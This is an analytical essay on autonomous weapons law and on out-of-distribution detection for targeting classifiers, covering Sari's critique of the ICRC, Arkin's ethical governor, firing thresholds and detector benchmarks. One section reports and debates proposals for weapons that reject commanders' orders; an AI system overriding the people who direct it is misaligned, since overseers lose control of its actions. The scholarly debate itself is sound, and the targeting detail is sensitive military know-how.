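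*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article about human control of autonomous weapons, opposes these weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do, because people can show more restraint than the law demands. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them. A gunner might let a lorry full of retreating conscripts go, for instance, although it is a lawful target. An anomaly detector would not suspend the attack, because the lorry is both familiar and correctly classified. The objection is a moral one about losing human restraint, and it would hold even if existing law allowed the weapon.

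### Sari's dilemma

Sari argues that the ICRC's position leads to a conclusion that the ICRC itself does not accept. His argument runs as follows:

1. People may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. This is the ICRC's claim.
2. The duty to verify applies to the particular object that the weapon will strike, not to a category of objects.
3. When someone activates an autonomous weapon, there is not yet a particular object to assess, and from then on the weapon selects its targets without human intervention.
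4. Therefore nobody who is allowed to make the required assessment is ever in a position to make it, and every use of an autonomous weapon is unlawful.

Anyone who holds the first claim must accept the conclusion or give up the claim. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept the conclusion, but the ICRC does not, because the ICRC would ban some autonomous weapons and only restrict the rest. States negotiating in Geneva also assume that some can be lawful.

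The conclusion would outlaw weapons that armed forces have used for decades. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that a broad definition of autonomous weapons already covers anti-radiation missiles, automatic point-defence systems and many loitering munitions. The Phalanx would become unlawful even when it shoots down a missile over open sea, where civilians are at little risk. Lieblich and Benvenisti's reasoning fits this case poorly, because a ship that destroys an incoming missile is hardly exercising power over an individual.

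Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should give up the first claim. He adds that the ICRC's distinction between technical tasks and legal determinations is unclear, because the parts of verification that a weapon performs involve questions of both fact and law.

### How the ICRC could answer

The ICRC's paper predates Sari's study but contains the material for a reply. The best reply is that a user can judge a particular object without knowing in advance which object it will be.

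Suppose that a commander sends a munition against enemy warships in a closed stretch of sea for one hour, after establishing that no other vessel there could match the target profile. The commander has judged that everything that could trigger a strike in that area and period is a military objective, and that judgement covers whichever ship the munition strikes. The munition still has to select a ship, but it does not have to determine the ship's legal status.

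On this answer, the duty applies to particular objects, but a person doesn't have to single out an object before judging it. This has some support in the ICRC's text, where the ICRC rejects "sweeping or anticipatory classification" of objects as military objectives but makes a partial exception for objects that are military by nature. The answer also explains why the ICRC insists on its restrictions, since they keep T small and stable enough for a person to judge as a whole.

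Sari could reply that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not let defendants justify attacks by the character of a whole zone. But those cases involved places where civilians lived, and the defence had not shown that everything the attackers might hit was military. They therefore differ from a case in which the user has established that every member of T is military.

A harder problem is that even a warship is not always a military objective. Under the ICRC's own reading of the law, destroying the ship must offer a definite military advantage at the time, which it may no longer do if the ship has surrendered. The judgement about T is therefore partly a forecast, and the ICRC asks only for reasonable certainty. The forecast also depends on the weapon's matching working as expected. On this answer, people still make the legal judgements, but much of the verification happens inside the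 machine. For a weapon like the Harpy, this division of labour is close to the one Sari describes.

The two positions still differ greatly where unfamiliar objects are likely. Suppose twenty tractors are working in an area and the classifier would mistake five of them for howitzers. If an OOD detector would flag four of those five, one tractor remains in T. The user cannot judge that every member of T is military, so the ICRC's position rules out the launch. Sari would ask whether the system could still verify targets with enough certainty, and whether the military benefit outweighed the likely harm. With one tractor in twenty still in T, he might well reject the launch too. A better detector could change his answer, but it would change the ICRC's only if users could be reasonably certain that no civilian vehicle would trigger a strike.

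The reply works less well for weapons that nobody can supervise. The ICRC would permit some of these, although they have only advance instructions to follow during flight, which the ICRC itself considers insufficient. Even if the ICRC argues that nothing more is feasible once the weapon is out of contact, by its own reasoning the attacker may then have to choose a different weapon that a person can still call off.

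## The view that a weapon should hold fire whenever it is in doubt

The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether a machine may make legal judgements. A different proposal is to build the weapon to break off an attack as soon as it detects possible harm to civilians. It would then not have to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive, as the rule of proportionality requires. Sari reports near-universal agreement that this rule is among the most difficult to apply.

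Sari presents holding fire when in doubt as a way of managing legal risk. The rule requires less of the technology, because the munition only has to detect that a bus has stopped beside the howitzer, not weigh the passengers' lives against the value of destroying the howitzer.

The same approach can be extended to doubt about the target itself, which Sari's option does not cover. A munition may correctly identify a howitzer next to a farmhouse, or it may find a vehicle in an empty field and be unable to identify it. If it does not fire on the howitzer, it is stricter than the law, which forbids only excessive harm. Whether it is also stricter if it does not fire on the vehicle depends on how much doubt the law tolerates, and states disagree about that.

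### The ethical governor

The engineering precursor to this proposal is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed with his students. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, and it was unclear when, if ever, the Department of Defense would use the system.

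The governor is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. When the robot proposes to use lethal force, the governor runs four checks:

1. **Identification.** The robot's perception software gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty. The certainty must exceed a level that people set before the mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** The strike must not break any of a list of rules drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, such as the ban on attacking hospitals.
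3. **Obligation.** The rules of engagement must positively require the strike.
4. **Proportionality.** There must be a combination of weapon and release point that keeps the expected damage acceptable, given the importance of the target.

If any check fails, the governor blocks the strike and reports the reason, so holding fire is the default.

Arkin's group tried this in a simulation, with a drone carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because its rules protected cultural landmarks, including the cemetery. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the strike because the settings for that mission permitted limited harm to civilians.

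A weapon following the rule Sari describes would have stopped when it detected the taxi. The governor instead ran a crude proportionality check, using a table that compared five levels of military necessity with four levels of damage. The researchers called the values purely hypothetical. The hold-fire proposal therefore keeps the governor's default but drops the proportionality check, which was its last and most contestable.

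The simulation also left out the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In both scenarios the drone had already identified the enemy correctly, and the researchers stated a major assumption that software would become able to identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty. They showed how software can use such a measure but did not test whether the measure would be accurate.

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot could be more cautious than a soldier because it does not need to protect itself, and so has no need to shoot first when it is unsure what it has found. He presents this as an expectation about future systems, and he lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining". He also cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General, in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating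 non-combatants. Such figures support his claim that soldiers often fall short of the law, but they are mostly evidence about anger and combat stress, and they do little to show that a machine would identify targets better.

### How sure the weapon has to be

Designers cannot take "any doubt" literally, because no sensor provides certainty and a weapon that required it would never fire. They have to choose how confident the weapon must be before it fires, and a short calculation from decision theory shows what that choice depends on.

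Let p be the probability that the object is a lawful target. Let W be the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of missing a lawful target, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the weapon fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it holds fire, it misses a lawful target with probability p, so the expected cost is pM. Firing has the lower expected cost when

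(1 − p)W < pM

Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + M), and therefore

p > W/(W + M)

Suppose the people who set the rule for the howitzer-hunting munition consider it 99 times worse to kill a farmer in a combine harvester than to let a howitzer go. Then W = 99M, and the threshold is 99/100 = 0.99. If the classifier gave the harvester a 94 percent match, the munition would hold fire because the match is below the threshold.

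The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms. If a wrongful strike is nine times worse than a missed target, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 999 times worse, the threshold is 0.999. The threshold reaches 1 only if M is zero, so anyone who wants a weapon to hold fire at any doubt is assuming that a missed target does no harm.

The expected loss from holding fire also depends on whether the weapon will get another chance. Suppose the munition can circle, look again and still strike nine out of ten of the howitzers it first passed over. The loss from holding fire then falls to a tenth of M, and the threshold rises from 0.99 to about 0.999. Arkin's argument about self-protection works in the same way. When a soldier is unsure whether an approaching car carries a bomb, M includes the loss of his own life, but an expendable robot with nobody to guard faces no such loss and can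 wait for stronger evidence.

### When holding fire is the more dangerous choice

The same formula gives a very different threshold for a gun that defends a ship against missiles. Suppose failing to stop a missile would be four times worse than shooting down something harmless. Then M = 4W, and the threshold is W/(W + 4W), or 0.2. The gun should fire at any object with more than a one-in-five chance of being a missile, even though most objects near that threshold would be harmless.

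Holding fire when in doubt is a good rule for a munition searching for howitzers over farmland, because a strike is irreversible and a delay usually does little harm. If the munition passes over a howitzer, it can come back. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to prevent an irreversible impact, and shooting down a stray drone by mistake would do comparatively little harm. When M, the harm from failing to fire at a real threat, is larger than W, the harm from firing at the wrong object, the probability threshold for firing falls below one half. A weapon that held fire at every doubt would then expose the crew to the worse of the two errors.

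How certain a ship's gun should be before it fires depends on what else the object could be. Suppose the object is either a missile that would kill 40 sailors or an airliner with 200 people on board. Counting only lives, the gun should fire only if the probability that the object is a missile is above 200/240, or about 0.83. The same gun would therefore need a low threshold in waters closed to air traffic and a high one beneath an air route, and somebody has to change the setting as the ship moves.

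The formula compares harms, and it can favour actions that the law forbids. At a threshold of 0.2, it would allow the ship to fire at an object that is probably civilian if the danger to the crew is great enough. Whether that is lawful depends on how certain the law requires an attacker to be.

### What the law counts as doubt

Additional Protocol I contains two rules on doubt. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) concerns objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

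Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Article 50(1) fits unfamiliar inputs better than Article 52(3) does. It covers doubt about a person's status from any cause, which could include a sensor reading that the software cannot interpret. Article 52(3) assumes that the attacker knows what kind of object is being targeted and is unsure only about its use. If a munition cannot distinguish a harvester from a howitzer, the doubt is about the kind of object, which the wording does not clearly address. The attacker would then have to rely on the general duty to verify targets.

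Sari collects the formulations that states and commentators have used to fill the gap. The last column of the table, which is not part of his comparison, shows how far each formulation could be converted into a probability.

| Source | Standard | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary (1987) | Seek more information even if there is only "slight doubt" | Close to 1 |
| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" | No figure follows |
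| Norway | Attack only if the target is "more likely than not" lawful | Above 0.5 |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | High, but no figure follows |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond "mere speculation" | Describes a belief, so none |

Only Norway's standard gives a number directly, 0.5. As a decision rule, that threshold would treat killing a civilian by mistake (W) as no worse than missing a lawful target (M). It makes more sense as a minimum, with the duty to do everything feasible requiring more certainty where an attacker can get it. Even as a minimum, it would rule out the ship's threshold of 0.2.

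The commentary's standard has the opposite problem, because a weapon programmed to follow it would hardly ever fire in a conflict where insurgents hide among civilians. Michael Schmitt and Eric Widmar observe that slight doubt will almost always exist in such a conflict. They are among the many writers who, Sari notes, reject the standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

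"Reasonable certainty" could mean a probability of 0.9 or 0.99, and the phrase gives no way to choose between them. Spanish doctrine also describes it partly as a procedure, in which an attacker in doubt should seek more information until reasonably certain. A munition with enough fuel to circle could follow that procedure, but a bomb already falling could not.

The American standard is the hardest to convert into a threshold because it requires an honest belief, which software does not have. The belief would have to be the commander's, and before launch it could only be about how well the weapon identifies targets. The US manual adds that being a male of military age is not enough on its own to justify attacking someone. No threshold can express this, because the rule restricts which evidence can justify an attack. A classifier trained on biased examples might give a man a score of 0.99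 based only on his age and sex.

Other authorities are no more precise. Israel's Supreme Court has required an army to have well-based information before it treats a civilian as taking part in hostilities, and called the army's burden heavy. The test in one expert manual that Sari cites is whether the doubt would lead a reasonable attacker to abstain, while another manual describes the threshold as unsettled. Sari concludes that looking for a fixed threshold is misguided, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistaken identification.

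Under the formula, no single number could be right for every attack, because W and M change from one to the next. A particular mission can still have a number, however, and software needs one. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the law and the development of military AI, describes the technology as inherently probabilistic. Somebody will therefore have to turn the legal standard into a setting, if only by leaving the manufacturer's default in place. A legal adviser might defend 0.99 for a particular munition and stretch of farmland by explaining which harms it balances, but could not derive the figure from the text of the Protocol.

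### Should a weapon be able to refuse an order?

A munition sent to find howitzers is doing what its commander wanted when it does not attack a harvester. But if a commander orders a strike on a particular building and the weapon breaks off because it detects a crowd outside, it is overriding that order. Writers disagree about whether a weapon should be able to do this.

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), argue that future AI systems should reject unlawful and mistaken orders. They think the duty to take precautions will require commanders to use such systems and respect their refusals. Under their "robot rules of engagement", several systems, each making one determination, would together keep verifying the target and reassessing proportionality, and would look for signs that the order came from human flaws such as revenge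 or self-preservation. If the systems found human error, they would reject the order even if it complied with the law of armed conflict.

The refusal Grimal and Pollard describe is far more ambitious than holding fire when in doubt. They assume machines capable enough to count, on the face of it, as "conscious", whereas an anomaly detector only has to register that an input is unusual. They compare refusal to an aircraft system that lowers the nose to prevent a stall when the pilot has made an error. But an automatic correction helps only if its trigger is reliable. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019.

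Soldiers' right to refuse orders varies by country. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, while Germany requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and to have an official purpose. A weapon modelled on the German rule would hold fire more often than one modelled on the American rule, so allies could not assume that their weapons would behave the same way.

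Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, disputes the assumption that refusal is an uncontroversial safeguard. He points out that many people endorse refusal, perhaps without realising, when they call for fail-safe mechanisms. Amnesty International objects that autonomous weapons cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that weapons able to do so would be less of a problem. But in his view, preventing people from violating the law does not enable them to comply with it. If the weapon refuses to attack the building with the crowd outside, the civilians survive, yet the commander has not followed the law. Holland Michel thinks the commander has lost the ability to follow or break it deliberately, and that this loss grows as the purpose of refusal systems becomes more explicitly legal.

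He accepts that the practical results might be indistinguishable from those of deliberate compliance, so his objection is not that refusal would endanger civilians. The objection is also weaker against a simple doubt threshold than against a machine that judges orders. A commander who understands the threshold and sets it at 0.99 intends the weapon to stop below that level, so each halt carries out the commander's intention. The objection is stronger if the manufacturer fixed the threshold and the commander does not know it.

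One way to return the decision to people is to let them overrule the machine. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) lists, among other requirements for deliberate refusal, a chain of command through which the user can override the machine's objection and make it carry out the order. Nobody can overrule a weapon that is out of contact, so any override must come before launch, when people can lower a threshold or switch off a rule. Arkin's governor allowed operators to deactivate individual rules, but changing the permanent set, which encoded the laws of war, required "two-key" permission. The governor would also permit lethal force only after somebody had assumed responsibility. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype companion component that advises operators on that responsibility before a mission.

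A weapon that holds fire when in doubt still strikes in clear cases, so it does not supply the human restraint that *Programmed to Obey* defends. The rules in Arkin's second scenario even required the software to engage enemy convoys, so it could not let one go.

### Objections and replies

Sari's main objection is that disengaging at any sign of civilian harm would severely limit a weapon's military usefulness. An enemy who learned the rule could also protect its guns by parking a civilian car beside each one. The loss of usefulness depends partly on the warhead. In the invented weapon data that Arkin's group used, a 500-pound bomb had a 90 percent chance of neutralising a small convoy but could harm civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had only a 20 percent chance but endangered civilians within 20 feet. Under a strict rule, the bomb would need an area of more than a square kilometre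 free of civilians, while the missile would need a circle about 12 metres across. Designers can therefore recover some usefulness with smaller warheads, although more strikes will fail. Smaller warheads do not help when the weapon cannot identify its target with confidence.

Sari points out that civilian objects are harder to avoid than civilians. Farmland is mostly civilian property, including crops, fences, barns and irrigation pumps, so a weapon that stopped at any risk of damage to it would almost never strike there. Designers could let the weapon disregard damage to crops and fences but stop for people and houses. A person would then have to decide in advance how much crop damage is acceptable to destroy a howitzer. That is a proportionality judgement, although an easier one than deciding how many deaths are acceptable. The proposal avoids such judgements completely only if the weapon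 tolerates no civilian damage.

A rule that stops an attack only at a sign of harm also fails if the detection software has discarded the people nearby as background. A safer rule would require positive evidence that the area is clear. This demands much more of a sensor, because trees, smoke and roofs can hide people, and the munition would have to treat any hidden ground as a reason to stop.

The most serious objection is that the threshold protects civilians only if the weapon's estimate of p is sound, and for an unfamiliar object such as the harvester it may not be. If the harvester scores 0.995, it passes a threshold of 0.99. Raising the threshold to 0.999 would prevent an attack on that harvester, but it would also prevent attacks on many real howitzers and might still allow one on the next unfamiliar machine.

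A better reply is to check for unfamiliarity before using the score. If an OOD detector flags the input, the weapon ignores the classifier's score and uses an estimate, made by people before launch, of what share of the unfamiliar objects likely to appear in that place would be lawful targets. Suppose the estimate is 0.2. Over farmland, where the threshold is 0.99, the munition holds fire. For the ship, the threshold is also 0.2, so a slightly different estimate would change the decision, and officers would have to settle beforehand whether the gun should fire at fast objects that its software does not recognise.

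This arrangement still depends on the detector. If the detector fails to flag the harvester as unfamiliar, the score stays at 0.995 and the munition attacks, because it treats a score that high as free of doubt.

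## Can a recognition algorithm tell that an input is unlike its training data?

A munition can hold fire on an unfamiliar object only if its software detects that the object is unfamiliar. The classifier's confidence score is not a reliable guide, since it labelled the combine harvester a howitzer with 94 percent confidence. In the past ten years, researchers have proposed dozens of scores for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. Most belong to one of five families, each of which measures something that tends to accompany unfamiliarity rather than unfamiliarity itself.

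### The highest softmax percentage

The simplest detector reuses the classifier's own output. It takes the largest of the softmax percentages, known as the maximum softmax probability,

s(x) = max pₖ(x)

and flags the input x if s(x) is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced it as a starting point for others to beat. They also showed why nobody should take the percentage at face value. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top percentage averaged 91. Real digits usually scored higher still, however. If one picked a correctly classified digit and a noise image at random, the digit had the higher score about 90 percent of the time. The percentage was useless as a statement of confidence but fairly good for ranking.

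The ranking goes wrong in two situations. An unfamiliar object gets a high percentage if it happens to resemble one class far more than the others, and a familiar object gets a low one if it lies between two classes, such as a tank half hidden by a wall. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces both errors to confusing doubt about which label fits with doubt about whether any label fits.

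### An ambulance and a tank

Suppose a classifier has three classes: tank, truck and artillery. Its camera records a tracked armoured ambulance, a type of vehicle that was not in its training images, and then a tank. The table gives the raw scores and the two detector scores calculated from them.

| Object | Tank | Truck | Artillery | Top softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.93 | −4.1 |
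| Real tank | 9.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.88 | −9.1 |

For the ambulance, the exponentials of the raw scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, which add up to about 59, so the top share is 54.6 divided by 59, or 0.93. For the tank, they are 8,103, 665 and 403, which add up to about 9,172, so the top share is 0.88. A detector that uses the softmax therefore ranks the ambulance as more familiar than the tank, and any threshold that flagged the ambulance would flag the tank too.

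The sums themselves, 59 and 9,172, are very different, and the softmax discards that difference. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to keep it. In its simplest form, their energy score is

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

where the z values are the raw scores. Lower energy means a more familiar input. The ambulance has an energy of −4.1 and the tank −9.1, so a threshold of −7 would flag the ambulance and pass the tank.

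Liu and colleagues also derived how the two scores are related:

log s(x) = E(x) + z_max

Here z_max is the largest raw score. For the ambulance this is −4.08 + 4.0 = −0.08, and for the tank −9.12 + 9.0 = −0.12. Adding the top raw score cancels nearly all of the gap between the energies, and the small difference that remains makes the ambulance look more familiar than the tank. The paper gives a real example, in which a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a top percentage of 100 to a familiar photograph and 99 to a picture of a house number, although their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

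### Why energy can fail too

If the network had given the ambulance raw scores of 9.0, 6.0 and 5.5, each five higher than before, its top softmax probability would still be 0.93. But its energy would be −9.1, the same as the tank's, so the detector would accept the ambulance as familiar.

Ordinary training does little to prevent an unfamiliar object from having low energy. Developers train a classifier by penalising wrong percentages, which does not set the overall level of the raw scores on which energy depends. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of the training images, because it raises the raw score of the correct class. But this does not limit how low the energy of an unfamiliar object, such as an ambulance, can be. An ambulance with tracks and a hull much like a tank's may well produce high raw scores, and therefore low energy.

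The opposite error, a false halt, is also possible. If fog lowers each of the tank's raw scores by 4.5, the classifier still gives "tank", the right answer, 88 percent, but the energy rises to −4.6 and the detector flags the input.

### Distance from the training examples

Before a network computes raw scores, it converts the image into a long list of numbers called features. Developers can record the features of every training image and measure how far a new image lies from them. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

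D(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary in training. The inverse of Σ gives more weight to differences from the average on features that vary little in training. Suppose the training tanks typically vary by ten units on one feature and by one unit on another, and the two features are unrelated. A difference of five units from the average adds (5/10)² = 0.25 to the distance on the first feature and (5/1)² = 25 on the second.

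This formula treats each class as a single bell-shaped cloud. The nearest-neighbour method avoids that assumption by measuring the input's distance to the k-th closest training image, but it requires storing and searching the training features.

The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, can reveal an unfamiliar object only if the network has learned features that set that object apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. When they compared a dog image with an image of a known class, the distance rated the dog as less familiar in only about 54 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. The network had learned to tell cats from vehicles, which didn't require it to learn what separates a cat from a dog.

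The ambulance could pass as familiar for the same reason. A network trained only to separate tanks, trucks and artillery can do so without representing a red cross on the hull, the detail that matters most in law. Two vehicles that differ in little besides the cross could then have nearly the same features in the network.

Even when the useful features exist, the other features may obscure them. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions among the features improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others.

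### Disagreement among several networks

Developers can train several networks on the same examples, each from a different random starting point. The training data push them towards the same answers on familiar images but leave them free to differ elsewhere, so disagreement is a sign of unfamiliarity. A common way to measure it uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has 100 percent and highest when all classes have equal shares:

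Disagreement = H(average of the networks' percentages) − average of the networks' entropies

If one network gives the ambulance 90 percent for truck and another gives it 90 percent for artillery, with 5 percent on each remaining class, the disagreement is about 0.46. If both networks divide their percentages evenly among the three classes, it is zero. The measure can therefore distinguish conflicting classifications from uncertainty shared by every network, which a single softmax percentage cannot do.

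The disagreement is also zero if both networks assign the ambulance a 90 percent probability of being a tank. Networks trained on the same images can have the same gaps, and Li and colleagues include ensembles among the remedies that do not solve the underlying problem. Hodge and colleagues consider this kind of approximation good enough for testing and for lower-risk systems, but not for most safety-critical systems in operation. Running five networks also takes roughly five times as much computing as running one, which matters in a small munition.

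### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. If developers train it only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The detector's score is the squared difference between the image x and the rebuilt version x̂:

R(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel used reconstruction in a second detector, which outperformed the softmax on some tasks but not all. Reconstruction does not depend on the classifier's labels, so it can respond to parts of the image that the classifier does not use.

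Reconstruction error measures how hard an image is to rebuild, and some unfamiliar images are easy to rebuild. An autoencoder may rebuild an ambulance well because it has learned plates, wheels and straight edges from trucks. It may rebuild a familiar tank poorly when the tank is in front of dense leaves, because the code cannot hold that much detail. Hodge and colleagues report that reconstruction is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the training distribution, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance between codes can help. Related models estimate how probable an image is, but Li and colleagues point to several studies in which such models assigned higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

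### How researchers grade a detector

Two measures dominate the literature. Both assume that higher scores mean more familiar inputs, so for energy one uses −E.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. A value of 50 percent is no better than chance, and 100 percent means every familiar input scores higher than every unfamiliar one. The 90 percent for digits against noise and the 54 percent for dogs were AUROCs.

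The *false-positive rate at 95 percent true-positive rate* (FPR95) measures performance at a single threshold. Researchers set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass, then calculate the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is a missed anomaly. Hodge and colleagues use "positive" to mean unfamiliar, so it is easy to misread one paper after reading another.

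The two measures can rank detectors differently. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Liu and colleagues found that energy cut the average FPR95 over six sets of unfamiliar images from 51 percent to 33 percent. On one of those sets, photographs of textures, the FPR95 improved from 59 to 53 percent, but the AUROC worsened from 88.5 to 85.2. A weapon uses one threshold at a time, so the error rate at that threshold is a better guide to what it would do than an average over all possible thresholds. Hodge and colleagues likewise advise engineers to require a specific pair of error rates instead of "a robust OOD detector".

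Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar objects are. Suppose a munition with an FPR95 of 33 percent scans 1,000 known vehicles and ten unfamiliar ones. It flags 50 of the known vehicles and about seven of the unfamiliar ones, and misses the other three. Only about one flag in eight marks an unfamiliar vehicle.

### Near and far

A cow differs from a tank in almost every way, while an armoured ambulance differs in a few details. For an algorithm trained to recognise tanks, researchers call the cow far out-of-distribution (OOD) and the ambulance near OOD. The results in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) show how much this distinction matters. Its detector uses a model trained on paired images and text, and compares each image with the names of known classes and with words for things outside them.

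| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | Missed at FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100, near | 37.3% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits, far | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | CIFAR-10, near | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits, far | 0.01% | 99.97% |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | NINCO, near | 60.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures, far | 18.2% | 96.7% |

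NINCO is a set of difficult photographs that researchers picked by hand. An AUROC of 84 percent would count as "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed but called debatable. At the usual threshold, that score corresponds to missing three in five unfamiliar images.

Part of the gap between near and far images comes from how the benchmark defines them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the standard benchmark sorts unfamiliar images for ImageNet into near and far by how hard they are to detect, so the near ones are bound to look harder. But for the CIFAR collections, the benchmark sorts images by how closely they resemble the training data, and the gap is just as wide.

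Older methods can do far worse on near anomalies. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-100, an ensemble version of the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 47 percent on near anomalies, slightly worse than chance, and missed 96 percent of them. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) cut the share of missed images from 34.7 to 4.3 percent in its headline comparison, but that result applies only to the images tested.

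Near anomalies, which resemble the training data, are more dangerous for a weapon than far ones. A far-OOD detector might catch most livestock and houses because they look little like artillery. Ambulances, harvesters and lorries are harder to flag because they share wheels, metal and engine heat with the military vehicles in the training set.

### Why a threshold may not carry over

Engineers can set the detector's threshold using only familiar data, for instance so that 95 percent of known vehicles pass. This controls how often the detector flags known vehicles, as long as conditions stay the same, but the share of anomalies it misses remains unknown. Engineers can also collect some anomalies and choose the threshold that best separates them from familiar data, but the threshold then depends on which anomalies they collected.

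Suppose known vehicles have energies between −8 and −11, and the engineers test the detector on cattle and farm buildings, which have energies between −2 and −4. Any threshold between −4 and −8 gives a perfect test result, so they choose the middle, −6. In the field, an armoured civilian bus has an energy of −7, so the detector treats it as familiar. A threshold of −7.5 would have flagged the bus but none of the known vehicles, but nothing in the test results favoured −7.5 over −6.

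The same problem affects a detector's other settings. According to *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), researchers developed and tuned most detectors on everyday photographs. To compare detectors fairly on other kinds of images, the paper searched for new settings on each benchmark, using sample anomalies where the benchmark supplied them. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a munition's designers can't use samples to tune a detector for objects they haven't anticipated.

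A detector's performance may not carry over to a different classifier either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of a single network design, each trained on ImageNet in a different way, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The kind of anomaly accounted for 34 percent of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of detector and training method accounted for another 21 percent, far more than the detector or the training method did alone.

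No detector ranked first on every network. SCALE had the best average rank across networks, at about fifth out of 21. Several top detectors did best on the plainly trained network that researchers usually use to develop such methods, and did worse on the others. The maximum softmax probability ranked low on average, although Li and colleagues describe it as highly competitive on standard benchmarks. The comparison across networks is the better guide for a designer who does not use a standard network.

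Krumpl and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier did not reliably improve detection. Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76 percent, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly as accuracy rose further (rank correlation −0.08). An army that installs a more accurate classifier would therefore have to test the detector again.

### What theory rules out

Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could learn to detect any anomaly from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined whether one can exist. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm A, given n familiar training examples S, comes ever closer to the best possible detector as n grows:

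average of [R(A(S)) − lowest achievable R] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero

R is the expected loss from mistakes on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The condition must hold for every mixture in some specified range, because nobody knows in advance which mixture the system will receive. Fang and colleagues prove that if the range includes every possible mixture, no algorithm satisfies the condition.

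When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no algorithm can reliably learn the best detector from familiar inputs alone. For example, a coarse infrared sensor may show a harvester and a howitzer as the same warm rectangle. If passing a harvester is as bad as flagging a howitzer, the best detector passes rectangles when 1 in 100 is a harvester and flags them when 60 in 100 are. The training set contains only howitzers, so it looks the same in both cases, and the algorithm must produce the same detector for both, however many howitzer images it learns from.

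A better sensor might remove the overlap, but Fang and colleagues show that even then, detection can be impossible to learn under some conditions. For one common type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but the number of possible black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades has more than 9,000 digits, so the guarantee is unlikely to help anyone decide how many images to collect.

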